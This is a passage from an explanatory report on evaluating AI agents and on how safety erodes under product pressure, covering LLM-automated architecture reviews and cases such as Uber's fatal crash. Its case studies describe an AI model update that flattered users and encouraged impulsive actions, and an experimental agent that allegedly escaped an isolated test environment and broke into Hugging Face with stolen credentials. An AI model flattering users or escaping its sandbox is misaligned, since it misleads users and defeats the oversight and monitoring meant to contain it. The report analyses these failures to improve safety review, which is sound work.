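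The main drawback of using LASR for an agent is that developers can review their own system without hearing from anyone else. They may be the people most annoyed by approval prompts and least exposed to any damage the agent does. Toth and Zörner are extending the catalogue to cover agentic development and AI engineering, which could help developers think of risks they haven't encountered. A sensible compromise might be to hold the first evaluation with a wider group, including someone who represents people the agent could harm, and to use a half-day review when the decision has to be reconsidered because of a new model or tool.

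### Reviews by language models

Language models could reduce the cost much further. In *Agents as Architecture Evaluators*, Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan (2026) automated both ATAM and its predecessor, SAAM. They took 39 published evaluations, 18 using ATAM and 21 using SAAM, and separated the information the evaluators started with from their conclusions. They then gave the starting information to four software agents, playing a customer, a manager, an architect and an evaluation team, which produced their own evaluations. The architect agent could reject a scenario that conflicted with the system's constraints and send it back to the manager agent.

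Two authors scored the results from 1 to 5. The completeness score reflects how many of the important risks in the published evaluation the agents also found.

| Method and model | Relevance | Completeness | Conciseness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAM, Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 140 s |
| ATAM, DeepSeek v3.2 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 196 s |
| ATAM, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 291 s |
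| SAAM, Gemini 3 Flash | 4.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 207 s |
| SAAM, DeepSeek v3.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 217 s |
| SAAM, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 391 s |

Kakran and colleagues summarise these results as 4.5 for relevance and 3.9 for completeness, in under five minutes and for less than $0.50 a run, but no single setup achieved all of this. The 4.5 comes from Gemini using ATAM, and the 3.9 from Claude using SAAM, which took six and a half minutes. With ATAM, completeness never exceeded 3.6. The saving is still very large, since they estimate that a conventional evaluation costs $5,000 to $10,000.

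The agents' main weakness was judging which risks mattered. They often listed more risks than the human teams, but mixed minor ones, such as mismatched software dependencies, with serious structural problems. They also found at least one risk that the original evaluators had missed. For Wargame 2000, the missile-defence simulator, Claude proposed a scenario about the time and cost of analysing realistic simulations.

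The test was easier than a real evaluation because the agents worked from clean summaries that human authors had already written. Kakran and colleagues describe the results as probably a best case. The models may also have seen some of the published evaluations during training, which would make the conclusions of those evaluations easier to reproduce.

Capilla, Díaz-Pace and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Supporting Quality Architecture Evaluation with LLM Tools*, compared Microsoft Copilot with student teams and experienced architects. Nine teams of six students spent four weeks applying ATAM to a delivery company's software, with one student in each team playing the customer. The researchers discarded two teams' work for poor quality and asked Copilot to find risks, sensitivity points and tradeoffs in the rest. Copilot usually found more than the students. One team had identified a single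 tradeoff, between security and performance, while Copilot listed six.

Copilot's longer list of tradeoffs wasn't necessarily better. Some of the extra tradeoffs involved cost or usability, which the researchers had told the students to ignore. Copilot also flagged a risk in almost every scenario, whereas the experienced architects found very few and dismissed several of Copilot's. Capilla and colleagues conclude that language models outperform people at generating candidate risks but not necessarily at evaluating them. The architects co-wrote the study and built their reference answers by refining the two best teams' scenarios, so the standard of comparison wasn't independent. Newer models may well be better at telling serious risks from trivial ones, but neither study tested the approach on a live industrial project.

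### What simulated stakeholders leave out

Even a more capable model would need information about what a particular owner wants. Capilla and colleagues note that the choice between qualities such as security and performance often depends on the customer's preferences, which a model can't work out without more information. In Kakran and colleagues' system, the simulated customer can answer questions only from its documents. If they don't specify how much harm the company will accept for faster work, the simulated customer has to leave the question open or make up an answer.

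Some of the best automated results also depended on real stakeholders. Kakran and colleagues found that the ATAM agents did much better when their input included candidate scenarios from the original evaluation, which people had proposed in a meeting. A team that replaced all its stakeholders would have no such scenarios to give the agents.

It would also lose the benefit the Army projects reported most consistently, better understanding among the people involved. Some of the people evaluating Wargame 2000 learned that their demand for reliability would slow the simulation. If software agents had held that discussion instead, they might have reported the same tradeoff, but the people demanding reliability would have learned of it only if they read the report and believed it. A simulated head of operations also can't take responsibility for three wrong emails a week.

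Models could still be useful for suggesting which stakeholders are missing. If a team asked a model whom a branch-deleting agent might harm, the model could probably name colleagues on the same server, whom the reconstructed Vibe documentation left out. The team would then have to find one of those colleagues and ask them.

If people see the model's long, fluent list of scenarios first, they may simply approve it, much as they approve an agent's commands. It would be safer for them to write their own scenarios before seeing the model's, then compare the two lists, as ATAM compares the utility tree with the wider group's scenarios. They can then discuss the scenarios that only the model listed, and use the ones that only they listed to see what the automated review would have missed.

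## How safety is traded away under product pressure

A company can evaluate an agent well, set a sensible limit on the harm it may do, and still exceed that limit a year later through a series of small changes, each made for a plausible reason. ATAM reviews aren't designed to catch this, because they mainly examine architectural risks and can miss commercial pressure. Safety researchers have studied such pressure for decades, mostly by analysing past disasters.

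### How organisations drift towards accidents

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes an organisation as working within three boundaries. Beyond the first it goes bankrupt, beyond the second its staff have more work than they will accept, and beyond the third it has accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to work to avoid overload. Both tend to bring the work closer to the accident boundary. People constantly try small variations in how they work and keep those that save money or effort, so the organisation can end up near that boundary without anyone deciding that it should.

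Layers of protection can hide a gradual loss of safety. If several defences guard against the same accident, weakening one has no visible effect while the others still work. Suppose one engineer removes an agent's approval prompts because a classifier checks every command. A colleague shortens the classifier's time limit because a sandbox contains any damage. A third engineer then gives the sandbox network access, believing that people still approve anything risky. Each decision would be reasonable if the other defences were intact.

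Rasmussen found this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. People responsible for cargo, passengers, schedules and docking had each tried to save time or money in their own area, and none of them could easily see the combined effect on the ship. Preventing the final mistake might only have postponed the accident, because another ordinary slip could have triggered it later.

Warning signs don't always stop the drift. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after a rubber O-ring seal failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers already knew about the problem and had added heat-resistant putty as an extra seal. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning safely. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) popularized the term "normalization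 of deviance" for this process, in which a departure from the standard gradually becomes the standard.

Safety can be traded away without anyone breaking a rule. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that the apparent violations before the Challenger launch were "actions completely consistent with NASA rules". Engineers and managers had together come to a view of the danger that let them carry on.

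*The ETTO Principle* (Hollnagel, 2013) treats such compromises as a normal part of work. ETTO stands for efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, the choice people nearly always have to make between spending time preparing a task and spending it doing the task. They rely on shortcuts such as "Normally OK, no need to check", or assume somebody else will check. A developer who approves an agent's fortieth command without reading it may be doing both. Hollnagel argues that a trade-off is never wrong in itself. It usually works, and people tend to call it a mistake only when the outcome is bad.

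Rasmussen and Vaughan started from disasters and traced their causes, so their accounts can't show how many organisations came under the same pressure and stopped in time. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, which makes the explanation more credible but doesn't show how common the drift is.

### Why delay is easier to see than prevented harm

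Rasmussen wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel," and a company can measure the drawbacks of its agent's safety checks more easily than their benefits. Every day it can count the seconds the checks add, the harmless actions they block and the users who leave. If a check prevents a deletion, there is no incident to count, and nobody can be sure there would have been one without the check.

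Two of Hollnagel's examples show that the time saved by a shortcut is easy to measure, while the danger can take much longer to appear. Air traffic controllers at Frankfurt sometimes shorten the standard phrases they use with pilots. At busy times they make about 700 transmissions an hour, so saving one second on each frees more than 11 minutes. In the other example, a circular-saw operator pushed boards past the blade by hand instead of using the stick provided, about 20 times a day for three months. He did this more than 1,500 times before he lost his thumb, and until then all his experience suggested that the stick was a waste of time.

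The same thing can happen with an agent. Suppose a company loosens a check, and serious incidents rise from an average of one a year to two. The time saved is obvious within a day. But if incidents happen at random, the chance of a quarter without one falls only from 78% to 61%, so a quiet quarter is very weak evidence that the change was safe. Suppose the company treats it as good evidence and loosens the check again, doubling the rate to four a year. There is a 22% chance that both quarters pass without an incident, even though the company has quadrupled its original risk.

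When a company measures delay more often than safety, the people arguing for speed will usually have better data than those arguing for safety. Regular tests with planted dangerous actions reduce this imbalance by letting the company measure safety as often as delay.

### Uber's test vehicle

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movements each time. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

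Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second at that point, while the software verified the hazard or the human operator took over. When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had also programmed the car not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe, so the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually.

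Uber said it had added the one-second delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. Braking hard for imaginary hazards would presumably have caused more of these collisions. Safety checks on AI agents involve the same tradeoff between missing harmful actions and blocking harmless ones.

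The delay alone probably didn't decide the outcome. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that if the car had braked as soon as it detected the emergency, within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly it could brake, it would still have hit Herzberg, but at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39.

The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving, might have done much more. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly and had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

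The companies had a technical reason for disabling Volvo's system. Volvo's radars and Uber's used the same frequencies, and there was no rule for which system's command the brakes should follow when the two conflicted. Uber later solved both problems by changing its radar frequency and working out a priority rule with Volvo. It resumed testing nine months after the crash with both systems active.

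The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, saying this allowed it to run more test vehicles. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, even though Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. The one-second delay relied on the operator paying attention, which the smaller crew and infrequent reviews made less likely.

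A commercial deadline may have driven these decisions, but this is less certain. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites press reports that Uber had tuned its braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects and was rushing to offer paid rides in Arizona by the end of the year. The claim about tuning came from two anonymous sources. The NTSB's findings about the delay, the disabled brakes and the smaller crew do not depend on whether there was a deadline.

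A structured analysis would have had a good chance of exposing the danger. All three decisions can be tested together with a single scenario, in which a pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk at night while the operator is looking down. Uber knew that people crossed in such places, since it trained operators to expect them. But someone would also have needed the power to delay testing, and Uber's self-driving division had no safety department. Its head of operations also did the safety manager's job.

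### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Although ChatGPT was mostly answering users rather than acting as an agent, the decision to release the update is unusually well documented.

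OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The new model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reaction and later called this decision "the wrong call".

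User approval was a poor measure because flattery can raise both measured usefulness and harm. For example, someone the model encourages to act on an impulse may well give it a thumbs-up. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so testers had only an impression to set against favourable figures. Before the Challenger launch, engineers in a similar position warned about the cold but, according to Columbia Magazine, didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers.

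The testers' warning was less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI also doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they often did, blocking every launch that made them uneasy would have stopped many good updates along with this one.

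An analysis using the measures OpenAI already had would probably have supported the launch, since the evaluations and the user trial both had favourable results. It would have helped only if somebody had turned the risk of sycophancy, which OpenAI had been discussing for some time, into a scenario. For example, a user might have described a reckless plan and asked for approval, with the share of answers that encouraged the plan as the response measure. The result would have either supported the testers' unease with a measurement or shown that they were wrong.

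OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches based on qualitative signals, even when its metrics look good. This account comes mainly from OpenAI, which has some reason to describe its own mistake as an oversight. But the company also admits that it knew about the testers' doubts and launched anyway, which reflects badly on it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious case of 2026 is harder to judge because much of the public account comes from an undecided lawsuit, but the basic facts are not in dispute. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that an AI agent had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that its agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

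California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes several further allegations:

- The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.
- OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with its models, although it includes them in public versions.
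- In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources.
- The attack was "entirely foreseeable", given what OpenAI knew about its models and how it tested them.

*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions.

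Even if all of California's factual claims are true, they don't yet show that OpenAI gave up safety for speed. Researchers can have a good reason to remove a model's safeguards during a test, since testing a model that refuses to attack anything reveals little about what it could do. But isolation and monitoring then have to make up for the missing safeguards, as Uber's operator had to make up for the missing automatic braking. It also matters whether staff ignored earlier escapes or missed them. If they saw the escapes and carried on because nothing bad had followed, that would closely resemble the normalization of deviance. If they never saw them, the main fault was in the monitoring, and investigators would still have to find out whether haste caused it.

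OpenAI's reply doesn't settle the question either. If every lab has the same problem, it may be technically hard, or the labs may all be under the same competitive pressure.

An evaluator could easily write a scenario for this case in which an agent under test, with its safeguards off, escapes its isolated environment. A useful response measure would be the time until somebody notices and stops it. California says OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. If an evaluator had asked in advance how long it would take to notice and stop an escape, they might have found that nobody knew.

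Other claims about product pressure are also unproven. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, alleging that they put speed to market and commercial gain ahead of users' safety (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). In October, OpenAI responded to a group of state lawsuits over ChatGPT by saying that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model.

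Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face attack supports that last point, because the models involved were experimental. The employees' fears are a reason to examine how the companies decide what to release, but they don't show that either company has weakened a particular check to ship sooner.

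### When loosening a check is justified

A company can loosen a check without giving up safety. Anthropic's auto mode stopped far more planted commands than people approving by hand did, so replacing manual approval, which looks stricter, may well have made users safer. Strict checks also don't protect users who switch them off.

Rasmussen gives a more general reason for caution about strictness, which is that when an organisation widens its safety margin, people tend to adapt until they have used up the extra room. Working close to a boundary that everyone can see may be safer than demanding a large margin that erodes unpredictably. For an agent, that might mean telling users exactly which commands can't be undone and asking about only those.

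Rules can also become too numerous to follow. Hollnagel cites a finding that emergency surgery on a broken hip involves about 75 clinical guidelines and policies. Staff who applied all of them thoroughly might not get the patient to the operating theatre in time. When there are too many rules, people have to decide for themselves which to skip, and it would be safer for the organisation to choose openly.

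Some tradeoffs may be much smaller than people feared. After the crash, Uber shortened its braking delay in steps, testing the effect as it went, then removed it and reported no increase in false alarms. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45, and had improved the software in other ways.

### Telling a justified change from erosion

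Four questions help separate a justified change from an erosion of safety. Did the team set its limit before it knew the result? Who could have refused the change? Did anyone measure the new design against the old one? Can the team reverse the change? The table applies these questions to the two cases with the most reliable public record.

| Question | Uber's cut from two operators to one | OpenAI's April 2025 update |
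|---|---|---|
| Limit set in advance? | Uber had no formal safety plan | No release test covered sycophancy |
| Who could refuse? | Nobody whose only job was safety | Testers could object, but their doubts didn't block the launch |
| Measured against the old design? | Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings that would have shown whether lone operators paid attention | Yes, but largely on how much users liked it |
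| Reversible? | Uber could restore the second operator, but not undo a death | Yes, the full rollback took about 24 hours |

A team can easily answer each question in a way that means little. It can set a limit so loose that every design passes, appoint a reviewer who never refuses, or base a comparison on the wrong measure, as OpenAI's update shows.

Comparing each version only with the one before it also lets small losses of safety accumulate. In the worked example, the operations agent's chosen design let 4% of dangerous actions do lasting harm, and the safety floor allowed at most 10%. Suppose each of ten updates raises this rate by a tenth of its current value. After the first update, a test of 300 dangerous actions would produce about 13 failures on average instead of 12, a difference too small to notice. After the tenth, the rate would be 10.4%, above the limit, even though no single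 update looked worse than its predecessor. The decision record's fixed trigger of 20 failures in 300 would probably have reopened the decision around the sixth update. The team should therefore keep the original design's results and compare every version with those.

A loosened setting can be hard to reverse even if restoring the old one takes minutes, because users may have built their work around the change. When Mistral's Vibe began to approve file edits automatically, developers could still undo a bad edit in any project under version control. After a few months without prompts, though, many would probably object if Mistral brought the prompts back. A time limit helps. If a loosened setting expires after a month unless somebody argues for keeping it, the people who want speed have to produce evidence, and restoring the check needs no new decision.

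The answers also matter more for some changes than others. A team can reasonably try an easily reversible change with willing users, but a single bad answer should be enough to stop a change that could permanently harm people who never agreed to it.

### Analysis as cover

A structured analysis can make a decision look more careful than it was. The choice between designs for the operations agent changed when the weight on safety moved from 54% to 56%, so a manager who wanted the faster design could easily have found defensible weights that favoured it. Leaving out a scenario has the same effect and is harder to spot. Naab found at Fraunhofer IESE that some stakeholders try to steer how results are interpreted.

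Safety can be traded away without anyone being dishonest. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had repeatedly acknowledged the danger, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk. Each acceptance made the next one easier to justify. A team that keeps decision records for its agent could do the same, citing the previous record each time as proof that the risk is acceptable. Written records make this drift easier for an outsider to trace afterwards, but they don't prevent it.

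The simplest protection is to write down, before the analysis begins, which results would stop the launch. If nobody can name one, the analysis may still identify risks, but the company shouldn't present it as the reason for launching. It also helps to record whether the company had already announced a launch date, because a reviewer who finds a serious problem a week before that date is under far more pressure than one who finds it three months earlier.

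Counting how often reviews change anything gives only limited evidence of how well they work. If reviewers reject one proposal in 20, there is a 36% chance that they approve 20 in a row. Teams may also fix the worst problems before a review, knowing it is coming. A company could learn more by occasionally submitting a design it knows to be unsafe, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands among ordinary prompts. If the reviewers approve it, their earlier approvals are weak evidence that those designs were safe.

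### Authority to stop a launch

After the crash, Uber set up a separate safety department and made its operational safety team independent of the engineers who develop and test the system. Any employee could report a concern and ask for testing to stop. Uber also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB concluded that these changes began to address the deficiencies it had found. There was little experience to test that conclusion against, because Uber was driving only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at the time.

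The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to apply before testing on public roads. Each application would include a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive operators, and a group of experts would evaluate it. Outside experts don't benefit from an early launch, but they depend heavily on what the developer tells them, and they can review a plan far more easily than the hundreds of small changes that follow it.

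A reviewer's authority may also cover the wrong decisions. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summary of a POLITICO report, describes a 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Bonta's office that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The hack happened the following year. The summary doesn't cover what the committee knew or could stop, so this isn't good evidence that such committees fail. But a committee that approves models for release might have no say over how researchers test them beforehand, and testing a capable agent can itself be dangerous.

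The right to request a halt is also much weaker than the right to order one, because a tester who can only request it must persuade someone who wants to launch, often without data to support the objection. NASA launched Challenger and OpenAI released its update in that situation. The worked example had the same problem on a smaller scale, when a check ran out of time and the action went ahead by default. A company can reverse the default for launches too, so that an unresolved safety objection delays the launch until the people who want it have tested the objection.

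Such a rule will delay some launches that would have been fine, and if it does this too often, managers will look for ways around it, as users do with approval prompts. The company can limit these delays by applying the rule only to launches that could cause irreversible harm. For other launches, it can release the change to a small group of volunteers and keep the old version ready. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it planned to do this for some updates, in an opt-in "alpha" phase. Volunteers can report what they notice, but those who are flattered may again report that they like the change.
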